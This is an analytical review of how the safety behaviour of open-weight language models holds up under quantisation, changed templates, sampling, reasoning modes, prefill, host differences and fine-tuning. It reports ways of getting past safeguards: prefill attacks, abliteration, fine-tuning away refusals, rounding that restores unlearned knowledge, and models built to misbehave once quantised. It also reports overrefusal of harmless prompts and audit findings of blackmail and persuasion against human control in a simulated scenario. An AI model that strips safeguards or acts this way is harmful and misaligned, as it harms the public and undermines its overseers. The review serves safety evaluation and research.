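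Wee and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in a demanding format that rounds both the weights and the activations to 4 bits. The original model scored 62.6% on SafetyBench, which tests whether a model picks the right answers to questions about safety. The quantised model scored 57.5% with the best ordinary method and 60.1% with the new one, which recovers about half of the loss. The gain on Qwen2 7B was only 0.3 points. These scores measure safety knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals.

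Quantisation can even repair damage done by fine-tuning. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) chose the rounding settings of fine-tuned models so that harmful and harmless requests became easier to tell apart in the models' activations. Across five versions of Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on data with different shares of harmful examples, the average harmfulness score fell from 37.3% to 7.6% at 8 bits. Accuracy on the fine-tuning task fell by less than a point.

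### When rounding brings back unlearned knowledge

Quantisation can restore knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and then applied six unlearning methods. With the methods that tried to keep the model useful, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose before quantisation and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Eight-bit quantisation made little difference. At 4 bits, AWQ and GPTQ preserved the unlearning no better than simple rounding.

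The knowledge returns because these methods change the weights very little. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.22 to 0.19 on a grid with values 0.10 apart, both the old weight and the new one round to 0.20, which erases the edit. On an 8-bit grid with values 0.006 apart, they round to different values. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation. On the coarser grid, a change of 0.01 would move only about one weight in ten to a different value, assuming the original weights are spread evenly between grid points.

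Zhang and colleagues note that unlearning methods deliberately make small changes to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Their usual training steps are at most about a thirtieth the size of those used to train Llama 3 8B. In one test that strongly supports the explanation, a model scored 0.3 out of 100 for reproducing the news articles after unlearning. Quantising it raised the score to 33.2, close to the 34.2 of a quantised model that had never undergone unlearning.

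Larger edits survive quantisation better but can do more damage to the model. Zhang and colleagues tried bigger training steps, restricted to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. For one method, this kept the score for reproducing the novels at about 16 after quantisation, compared with 76 without the change. For another method, it reduced the model's scores on two tests of truthfulness and factual knowledge to almost zero.

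News articles and novels are also a poor stand-in for weapons-related knowledge. *KUDA* (2026) proposes a newer unlearning method and includes a test on hazardous knowledge. The forgetting largely survived both 8-bit and 4-bit rounding. The failure that Zhang and colleagues found is therefore not inevitable, but an unlearning result for a 16-bit model does not guarantee the same result for the 4-bit copy that people may run.

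Refusal training doesn't seem to disappear in the same way. If rounding simply erased it, quantised models should drift back towards their base versions, and Kaya's Llama would not have become more cautious. Rounding doesn't undo abliteration to any useful extent either. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that 4-bit rounding partly erased the edit in an abliterated Qwen3 4B. The model's internal separation of dangerous from harmless requests improved, but it still gave harmful replies to 87.5% of forbidden requests, down from 90.4% before rounding.

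Attackers can also exploit rounding. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Kaya cites, showed that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once a user quantises it.

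## Comparisons of the same weights under different serving conditions

A host can change how often a model refuses without changing its weights. The model's input is a single sequence of tokens, in which the chat template, the system prompt and any prefill surround the user's request. In a reasoning mode, the model first writes out reasoning, which becomes part of the input for its answer. Sampling settings affect only how each token is chosen.

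### Chat templates and system prompts

Refusal training for chat models usually uses conversations in the model's own template. If the serving software omits or misapplies that template, the request arrives in a form that the training covered less well.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three small models. The paper mainly studies distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, but it also tests the small models before distillation. The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, on 1,600 harmful prompts.

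| Input format | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat template | 12.2 | 11.6 | 17.7 |
| Template without start-of-text and end-of-turn markers | 16.4 | 15.7 | 32.4 |
| Template without user and assistant markers | 22.3 | 17.8 | 48.8 |
| Plain-text instruction format | 35.4 | 17.8 | 33.9 |
| Request alone | 35.7 | 14.5 | 32.1 |

Every departure from the template raised the rate, which nearly tripled for Llama when the template was missing. Qwen's rate was highest with a damaged template, so a partly broken format can be less safe than none. On a second set of harmful requests, switching from the chat template to the plain-text format raised the rates by only 4 to 9 percentage points. The last two rows also don't fully isolate the template's effect. For example, removing Qwen's template also removed the short default system prompt it contains.

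A host could make this mistake by accident, for example by installing an edited model like Fafuła's Gemma without noticing its outdated template.

A system prompt reaches the model as more text in the same sequence, and only the template's markers distinguish it from what the user wrote. Qi, Zeng and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment gives a rough idea of its effect, because they used a different system prompt with each kind of training data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of reply to between 0 and 18 of the same 330 requests (0% to 5.5%), depending on the system prompt. They didn't write these prompts to test how far a system prompt can move refusals, so other prompts could probably produce a wider range. The prompt that produced 0% didn't prevent harmful replies after obedience training, so a system prompt that looks safe with one set of weights may not be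 safe with another.

### Sampling

At each position the model gives every possible next token a score z. The software turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature T:

p(token) = exp(z / T) / sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens.

Lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent, which is safer only if the model was already more likely to refuse than to answer. Suppose a reply can begin in only two ways, and at temperature 1 the model begins with a refusal 90% of the time and with an answer 10% of the time. The odds of refusal are 9 to 1, and halving the temperature squares them to 81 to 1, so the model answers about 1.2% of the time. At temperature zero it always refuses. If the chance of refusal at temperature 1 were only 40%, the model would always answer at temperature zero.

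Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that determine the software's random choices). A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% of requests in the most stable model and 28% in the least stable.

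Some of those changes were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests with a changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Labels were by far the least stable when requests were for copyrighted text, and very stable when they were about self-harm. A test with many copyright requests would therefore make a model look more erratic than a test about weapons might.

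Raising the temperature did not increase average compliance, which was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because the replies were less coherent. But it did make a single reply less representative of the model's usual behaviour. For Llama 3.1 8B, one reply matched the majority label from five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Random variation also helps a user who keeps retrying. If a model complies with probability p on each try, it will comply at least once in n tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 64% for p = 5% and n = 20.

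Even at temperature zero, a hosted model may not give the same reply to the same prompt twice. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. A machine that keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gets 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,001. Serving software often processes several requests together, which can change the order of the additions and therefore the model's scores for possible next tokens. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks.

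In Larsen's tests at temperature zero, all five replies were identical for 73.4% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B but only 17.6% of requests to Qwen 2.5 7B. Kaya's reruns of 16-bit models with other software produced identical text, so the differences between replies come from how the software runs the model.

A model's wording can change between runs without its decision changing. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) repeated each prompt five times at temperature zero. For DeepSeek-V3, 98% of the repeats differed in wording, but the safety label never changed. Larsen, also at temperature zero, found that labels changed on 5% to 12% of requests. Part of this difference may come from Larsen's judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but the judge labelled the replies inconsistently for nine of those requests. The two studies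 also used different models and requests.

### Reasoning modes

Some models can either answer directly or write out their reasoning first. The template usually controls which they do, for example by opening a reasoning block or supplying an empty one. One might expect a model to make better decisions about harmful requests if it reasons first.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found little support for this in four open-weight models. They generated 32 replies to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without, and compared the majority decision in each set. The decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and whether the prompts were harmful. The changes mostly made a model more compliant, or less compliant, with harmful and harmless requests alike. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B Think and Phi-4 Reasoning tended to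 comply with more harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones. Gpt-oss-20b did the opposite, so no model improved on both kinds of request.

One reason may be that whether the models would refuse was largely determined before they began to reason. A simple classifier could predict refusal from a model's activations at the first reasoning token, scoring 0.84 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and generated several final answers from that point, which mostly agreed with one another. This resembles what Qi and colleagues found about the first few tokens of ordinary replies, but here the early tokens are part of the reasoning.

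Other studies of the same model family found different results. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared the two modes in Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and found that refusal rates changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning made the smallest Qwen3 model and the 235-billion-parameter version riskier, but made mid-sized models safer. They attribute the larger model's result to a strong tendency to help, which led it to treat harmful requests as if they had legitimate purposes.

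The choice of prompts could explain some of the disagreement. Ri and colleagues used difficult, adversarial requests because their models already refused most of the standard ones. Gao and colleagues used harmful requests at three levels of severity and rated whether the model refused and how dangerous and usable each answer was. Together, the results don't support a general rule that reasoning makes a model safer or less safe.

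A test should report whether the model ran with reasoning on or off. Russinovich notes that tampering experiments rarely do so, although the mode affects the results and an attacker can choose it. If the original model ran with reasoning on and the edited model ran with it off, either the edit or the change of mode could have caused any difference in the results.

### Prefill

Anyone who runs the weights can write the first few words of a reply for the model to continue, and so can customers of a host whose API allows it.

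Refusal training acts mostly on the first tokens of a reply, so a prefill can bypass much of its effect. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that every open-weight model it tested was vulnerable, including models that mostly resisted the same requests when asked normally. The size of the effect varies. In Kaya's tests, the unquantised Qwen2.5 3B almost never complied with a harmful request without a prefill, but the eight-token prefill described earlier raised the share of harmful replies to 18.0%. Kaya does not consider prefill a realistic attack on downloaded weights, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals directly. The vulnerability may matter more to a host whose customers can't edit the model.

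A host can also use inserted text to make a model more cautious. Ri and colleagues tested starting a model's reasoning with a five-word safety reminder. Olmo's compliance with harmful requests fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. The effect on gpt-oss-20b was much smaller. Its compliance fell from 26.5% to 22.5%, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 44.9% to 48.8%. Like a system prompt, the reminder works only while the host keeps inserting it.

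### Kimi K3 on two hosts

Moving to a different host can change several of these conditions at once. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) compared two services offering Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3, which launched on 16 July 2026 and had its weights released on 27 July. An early government evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), concentrated on hacking, so Agarwal looked at refusals, honesty and other behaviour.

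One set of requests went to Moonshot's own service through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to hosts. The other went to Together AI, which served the official weights in a 4-bit format. The refusal test was XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous.

| | Moonshot | Together AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | On | Off |
| Host's filter | On | None |
| Harmless prompts refused | 70% | 4% |
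| Unsafe prompts refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Honesty score, from 0 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.508 |
| Blackmail in a simulated scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Attempts at persuasion on topics that undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

When Moonshot served Kimi K3, the model appeared to refuse most harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Agarwal attributes these refusals to a filter that Moonshot runs in front of the model, rather than to caution in the model itself. The main evidence is that most of the harmless XSTest prompts got an empty reply, as did 93.1% of a set of harmless multiple-choice questions about biology. A model that declines a request normally writes something, so empty replies suggest that another program stopped the exchange. A filter is a plausible explanation, though there are other possible causes, such as a reasoning model using up its output allowance before it reaches the answer.

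Customers who move from Moonshot to Together may also lose some protection against unsafe prompts. Moonshot's service failed to refuse 2% of them, while Together's failed to refuse 13.5%. If the filter accounts for the difference, Together's customers had only the refusal behaviour trained into the weights.

Filters can distort tests of knowledge too. Agarwal gave the biology questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its provider blocked 757 of the 1,273. The model scored 65.1% on the questions that were not blocked, but 26.4% when the blocked questions were counted as wrong.

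#### Why the honesty gap has no clear cause

Agarwal attributes the differences in honesty and blackmail to the reasoning mode. The experiment can't establish this, because the host, the filter and the reasoning mode changed together. The audit also left sampling settings at each provider's defaults, which may differ.

A filter could in principle produce the whole honesty gap if reasoning makes no difference and the scoring counts empty replies as honest. On Together's service, the model was dishonest on about 49% of prompts. If Moonshot's filter blanked 88% of the model's replies at random, dishonest replies would fall to 6% of prompts and the score would rise to 0.94. It would be surprising if a filter blocked that many questions unrelated to weapons, but the audit doesn't report how many honesty prompts came back empty. Alternatively, reasoning might make the model more honest, or more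 likely to notice that it is being tested. The two overall scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The next experiment could turn reasoning on at Together and leave everything else the same. Any change beyond run-to-run variation would then come from the reasoning mode. Isolating Moonshot's filter is harder, because an outsider can't switch it off. A researcher could compare the two hosts only on prompts that Moonshot answered, with the same reasoning mode and sampling settings. This would exclude the empty replies, but the remaining prompts would probably be milder than the full set.

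Comparisons like these also need a measure of noise. In Kaya's study of quantisation, the 8-bit copies provided one. For hosts, an evaluator could get one by running the same test twice on one service before comparing it with another. A difference between hosts no larger than the difference between those two runs would be little evidence that the hosts behave differently.

The original comparison is still useful to a company choosing between the two services. The company needs to know how each complete system behaves, whichever layer is responsible. But it is a mistake to treat the result as a property of the weights.

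#### Discrepancies in the audit

The audit's figures also need checking. Its appendix gives XSTest results of 44.177 for unsafe prompts and 98.000 for safe ones, but does not identify the service that produced them. These results match neither pair of refusal rates in the main text. The 98 could be Moonshot's figure for unsafe prompts, mislabelled, but nothing in the main text corresponds to the 44.177. The methods section lists 250 unsafe prompts, and 86.5% of 250 is not a whole number. The 86.5% would fit 173 of the 200 unsafe prompts in the published XSTest.

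The explanations of the blackmail figures are also inconsistent. In the main text, 22% and 26% come from scoring the same replies from Together's service in two ways. In the appendix, they are the spread between the two services. The audit describes all its logs as public but lists Kimi K3's individual answers to the two knowledge tests as missing from the public collection.

This is one auditor's work, and Moonshot had not responded when Agarwal published it. A modest error would not remove the gap between 70% and 4%, and the empty replies are a plausible cause of it. The exact rates are less certain, and anyone using them to estimate how often Kimi K3 refuses would first have to recount them from the logs.

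### Checking which model a host serves

Agarwal recorded the model name that each service reported. A name doesn't prove that the two services ran identical weights, because a host could round the weights further, substitute a cheaper model or load the wrong version by mistake.

Comparing how often each reply occurs is a better test than comparing replies word for word. The customer sends the same short question many times to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, with the same template and settings, and checks whether the two sets of replies could plausibly come from the same source. Word-for-word comparison is a poor test because, on Larsen's figures, two runs of the same copy of Qwen 2.5 7B would often differ even at temperature zero.

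For example, suppose the trusted copy answers "yes" 600 times out of 1,000 and the host's model does so 520 times. The proportions differ by 0.08. The standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022.

The observed difference is about 3.6 times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In practice, a customer would use many questions and compare whole replies, which gives a substitute model more opportunities to behave differently.

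Partial substitution is harder to detect. If the host sent only one request in ten to the cheaper model, the expected difference would shrink from 0.08 to 0.008. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the customer would need about 100 times as many. A host could also recognise test questions that customers use repeatedly and send those to the genuine model.

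A hidden system prompt, a different temperature or a faulty template would change the replies even if the weights were correct, so a clear statistical difference alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The *DiFR* comparison of five Llama hosts had this problem. An auditor who suspects substitution therefore has to rule out these other causes first, ideally with the host's cooperation.

The test also depends on having a trusted copy. Many people can run an 8-billion-weight Llama model themselves, but Kimi K3 would take up about 1.5 terabytes even at 4.25 bits per weight, so most of its users would have to treat another host as the reference. Customers of a closed model can't make an independent copy. They can compare the service with its own earlier replies. This may reveal that something has changed, but it can't confirm that the service originally ran the advertised model.

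A host that passes an identity test may not offer the same protections as the developer. These tests typically use harmless questions that a filter wouldn't normally block, so two hosts could give closely matching results and still handle dangerous requests very differently.

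## Release tests and field observations of open-weight models

A developer who publishes weights can't control how other people change them, so testing only the released version misses much of the risk. The developer can estimate some of this additional risk by tampering with the model before release. Once the weights are public, outsiders can count the modified copies that people share and collect reports of misuse, but they can't observe most use.

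### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a near-final version to make it as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Developers of earlier open models had reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests, which is of limited use if an attacker can retrain it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

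They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its ability on tests such as GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions. They then tried to make it more capable in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on specialist material and to make better use of a web browser. For hacking, they used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

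The biology results changed a great deal. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline. The zero therefore didn't measure the original model's knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same problem with the original Llama models. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the browser and the removal of refusals. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

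Fine-tuning gpt-oss made little difference to its hacking performance. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The gain on the hardest capture-the-flag challenges was within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor OpenAI's closed model o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

To decide whether these results were acceptable, OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High threshold in its safety framework, which a model reaches in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the others. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points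 better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI released the weights, and Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to that decision.

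Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models they compared with gpt-oss, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, which makes their conclusion of a small added risk more credible. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. A real attacker must also get past OpenAI's external safeguards and may get much less. If those safeguards work, a downloadable model nearly as capable as o3 gives attackers capabilities they did not already have.

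Judging each release by what it adds to existing models can also permit a large increase in risk over time. If every new model may score three points higher than the best one available, ten releases could raise the score by 30 points without any of them failing the test. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering the absolute risk too. They also say they may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. Anyone who later develops better methods can apply them to the same weights.

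In the study, a developer removed its own model's refusals before release and published the results, though some people were still complaining in July 2026 that no major developer had published such a test. The study doesn't seem to have made such tests routine. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues still listed tests of tampered models among the open technical problems and described them as necessary for evaluating the risks of open weights.

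### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

An attacker gains little by removing refusals from a model that already does what they want. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government bodies that test AI models, published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or to attack a simulated company network.

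So Kimi K3 had little refusal behaviour to lose on tasks like these. But Moonshot's external safeguards don't apply to copies run from the released weights. If Moonshot was already filtering questions about biology, as Agarwal's audit suggests, it could have screened hacking requests in the same place.

However, a model may attempt a hacking exercise and still refuse an openly criminal request. Before Hadetskyi and colleagues edited the previous model, Kimi K2, it refused every cybersecurity request in their test. The two tests used different models and very different tasks, so the government result doesn't establish that Kimi K3 would never refuse.

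Kimi K3 was also well behind the best closed models. The simulated attack on a company network had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 (the most capable open-weight model at hacking as of June 2026) reached step 11, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

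UK AISI and CAISI tested the US closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. The public versions have those safeguards on. The gap in scores therefore reflects a difference in ability. It could be smaller or even reversed for an attacker who can't get past the safeguards on the stronger models, but the assessment did not measure this.

Even the weaker result was an advance on the year before, when neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete OpenAI's simulated attacks unaided. The simulations were different, and the newer one had no active defenders and a route deliberately built through the network. Still, a 2025 judgement that an open-weight model posed little hacking danger would be a poor guide to the danger from an open-weight model in 2026.

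### A terrorism test that included stripped models

Neither release test compared a model with the modified versions that people share. A pilot test of terrorist misuse came closer, because two of its 27 models were abliterated. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports the results from nearly 2,500 responses, about 90 per model. The London-based non-profit asked each question once, in English, with no follow-up.

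The two abliterated models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The published summary doesn't give the rates for their unmodified counterparts, so it doesn't show how much of this compliance came from abliteration. As a rough comparison, 57% of responses across all 27 models were full refusals. If every model answered the same number of questions, the other 25 must have fully refused about 61% on average, compared with at most 11% for either abliterated model.

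That average could be misleading because the models varied, and two Mistral models ranked at the bottom alongside the abliterated ones. If the abliterated models started out as permissive as the Mistral models, removing their refusals changed much less than the averages suggest. Testing each original beside its modified copy, as the laboratory experiments did, would show how much the removal changed.

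The pilot is more informative about how to count refusals. In 15% of responses, the model began by refusing and then supplied the content anyway. Judging by the opening words alone would have given a refusal rate of 72% instead of 57%. Compliance also rose from 17% to 42% when the testers presented the same request as research. A provider could ask customers who say they are researchers to prove it, but nobody can make that check on a downloaded copy.

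In Tech Against Terrorism's tests, Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest, and the organisation concluded that being open or closed was not what separated safer models from less safe ones. That may be true of the models as tested, but it doesn't mean that their safeguards are equally durable, since anyone can download Falcon3 and edit it.

### How many modified models there are

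Abliterated models are now easy to find. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models, listed over 6,000 of them, up from about 600 in 2024. In September, NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, put the number at more than 5,000 and said there had been none in 2023. NCITE does not explain its lower figure, which may come from an older count or a different search.

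*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a broader definition and found over 11,000 models, nine months before the count of 6,000. It included "uncensored" models of every kind, including those that people had fine-tuned rather than abliterated. Starting from a small set of known examples, it mapped which models derived from which others and which data they used, and trained a program to recognise more. A search for the word "abliterated" would miss any modified model whose maker called it something else.

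These are counts of published models, not of separate edits or users. One person may publish the same edit in several quantised sizes, and each can appear as a new entry. Some edits also work poorly, as the tests of Qwen3 14B and Mistral Large showed. However, any number of people can use a single good copy, and nobody has to publish an edit to use it. The increase since 2024 is good evidence that more people are making and sharing these models, but much weaker evidence about how many people use them and for what.

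Some of those uses are legitimate. In Michigan Public's report, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, mentions cybersecurity research, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE says police could use such models to simulate terrorist attacks. Schwartz also says that removing refusals used to take a senior data scientist, but that anybody with a $400 laptop can now do it.

### Reports of misuse

The clearest official report that open-weight models contribute to attacks comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and concerns hacking. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which the agency posted in November, describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used software that lets AI agents search for and exploit weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*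 (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that this software is widely available and that attackers combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

The rise fits an earlier NCSC forecast that most threat groups outside the leading ones would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open models. But the November warning, as Martin reports it, doesn't say how many attackers used open-weight models, how many bought illegal access to closed ones, or whether anyone had removed a model's refusals. Attackers may not have needed to remove them, since gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking tests and Kimi K3's safeguards let it attempt similar tasks. These attacks could therefore be evidence about the danger of capable open-weight models but not about tampering.

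The NCSC also said that the weaknesses were not new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It said AI had made the attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. Refusals that made attacks slower or more expensive could therefore still be useful, even if they only withheld help that a skilled attacker didn't need.

Evidence about terrorism is thinner. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths, but its summary doesn't give the number that involved open-weight or modified models. The US House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) says NCITE has found extremists turning increasingly to models without safeguards. Michigan Public gives the example of someone in a pro-ISIS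 chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. The claim is evidence of interest in these models, though the person may have been boasting.

The best-established misuse involves images rather than text. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite text models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

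Reports like these can establish that misuse happens, but not how much harm an intact safeguard would have prevented. Suppose the police find that an attacker got instructions from an abliterated model. To estimate that harm, they would also need to know whether the original model would have refused, whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, and whether the instructions made any difference to the attack. A list of incidents doesn't show how often the original would have refused such requests, or how many of the people it refused would have found another source. If those proportions were 80% and three quarters, an intact safeguard would have withheld the help in only 20% of cases.

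The lists are also incomplete. A person who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with a provider, so investigators usually learn of it only if they seize the computer or the person talks. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that a model is harmless. The provider of a closed model can count the requests it blocks, but it can't see what the blocked customers do next.

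### Why a release can't be recalled

The developer of a served model can respond to misuse or a serious fault by changing or withdrawing the model for every user at once. OpenAI did this when it withdrew the excessively flattering version of GPT-4o. Customers were sending their requests to OpenAI's computers, so the company only had to change which weights processed them. Customers didn't have to do anything, and those who preferred the faulty version couldn't keep it.

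The developer of an open-weight model can delete the files from a repository and publish a corrected version. Users with good intentions may well switch, particularly if the fault affects their own work. But deletion doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere. People who want the model because of its fault are among the most likely to keep the faulty version.

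Repositories face the same limit when they remove modified copies. Hugging Face could delete every model labelled as abliterated, which would make such models harder for casual users to find, but anyone with the original weights and a copy of an editing tool could make the edit again. The developer of one popular tool told the US broadcaster NPR, in a report republished by Michigan Public, that he was working to keep it available in case platforms took down the models.

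Large models are a partial exception, because few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves. Most depend on a third-party host, so if the main hosts agreed to stop serving a model of that size, its use would probably fall sharply. But the hosts couldn't stop a company, government or criminal group with enough hardware from running its own copy or selling access to it. Casper and colleagues accept that ending a service can make a model much less accessible, but say there is no reliable way to prevent people from using and sharing existing copies.

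The timing of tests therefore matters more for open weights. If a developer only serves a model, it can limit a hazard found a month after launch to about a month of exposure. If the weights are public, exposure continues until people stop using the model, perhaps because better ones have replaced it. Serving a model first lets outsiders look for problems while the developer can still fix them. Casper and colleagues recommend more work on staged releases for this reason. Moonshot served Kimi K3 for 11 days before publishing the weights, and the government assessment came out on the seventh day.

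## Trials of safeguards designed to survive access to the weights

Ordinary refusal training is easy to remove from a downloaded model, so several research groups have designed safeguards for cases where the attacker already has the weights. Other researchers have since tried to break some of these safeguards.

### Rehearsing the attack during training

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) trains a model against the fine-tuning that an attacker might use. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied it to Llama 3 8B Instruct. For the biology version, they first used an unlearning method to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons. Then they repeatedly made a temporary copy of the model, fine-tuned it for 64 steps as an attacker would, and adjusted the original's weights so that the next attack would recover less. In simplified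 form, the training minimises

λ × average of H(attack(θ)) + R(θ),

where θ stands for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. H is high if the attacked model predicts hazardous text confidently. R is high if the model has lost ordinary ability before any attack, and λ sets how much H counts relative to R.

The biology version used λ = 4. Suppose one set of weights has H = 0.9 and R = 0.1, and another has H = 0.3 and R = 0.5. The totals are 3.7 and 1.7, so training would favour the second set, even though it is worse at ordinary tasks.

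TAR lowered Llama's accuracy on general knowledge questions from 67.3% to 54.7%, and Hossain and colleagues later measured a large loss in another TAR model. But fine-tuning attacks recovered much less. Across up to 26 different attacks, the TAR model answered an average of 35.2% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for the original Llama and 61.3% for the best earlier method. Guessing would score 25%. A version of TAR for refusals helped less. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against it, compared with 72.5% for the original.

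An average over many attacks can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. If 22 attacks left accuracy at 27% and the other four restored it to 70%, the average would be 34%, but an attacker would need only one of those four. TAR has weak spots of this kind. Tamirisa and colleagues found that its resistance to LoRA-style fine-tuning varied.

### Small changes to the test

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* used the original developers' models and code to rerun the published tests of TAR and of RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise.

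Changing the random seed or the order of the training data was enough to defeat both defences in some runs. The researchers repeated three of the TAR attacks five times each with different random seeds. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded. In the reruns, the best run of each attack raised accuracy on the biology questions above 60%. The original RepNoise tests used the training data in a fixed order. When the researchers shuffled it, some runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

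Replacing the custom training code with a widely used library also made the attacks more reliable. An early TAR model scored about 25% when asked questions in the standard test format, but over 45% when the researchers put the same questions in Llama's chat template and read its full answers. The second version fixed this but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

The reruns also suggest why TAR had looked strong. In attacks that tended to fail, the training error jumped in the first few steps, and the large updates that followed may have damaged the model. Attacks that avoided the jump consistently recovered the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen something similar in an earlier design, where the simulated attacker's error rose sharply and then quickly fell. They chose a different H to prevent this, but the final model seems to have kept some of the weakness.

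### Making harmful training destroy the model

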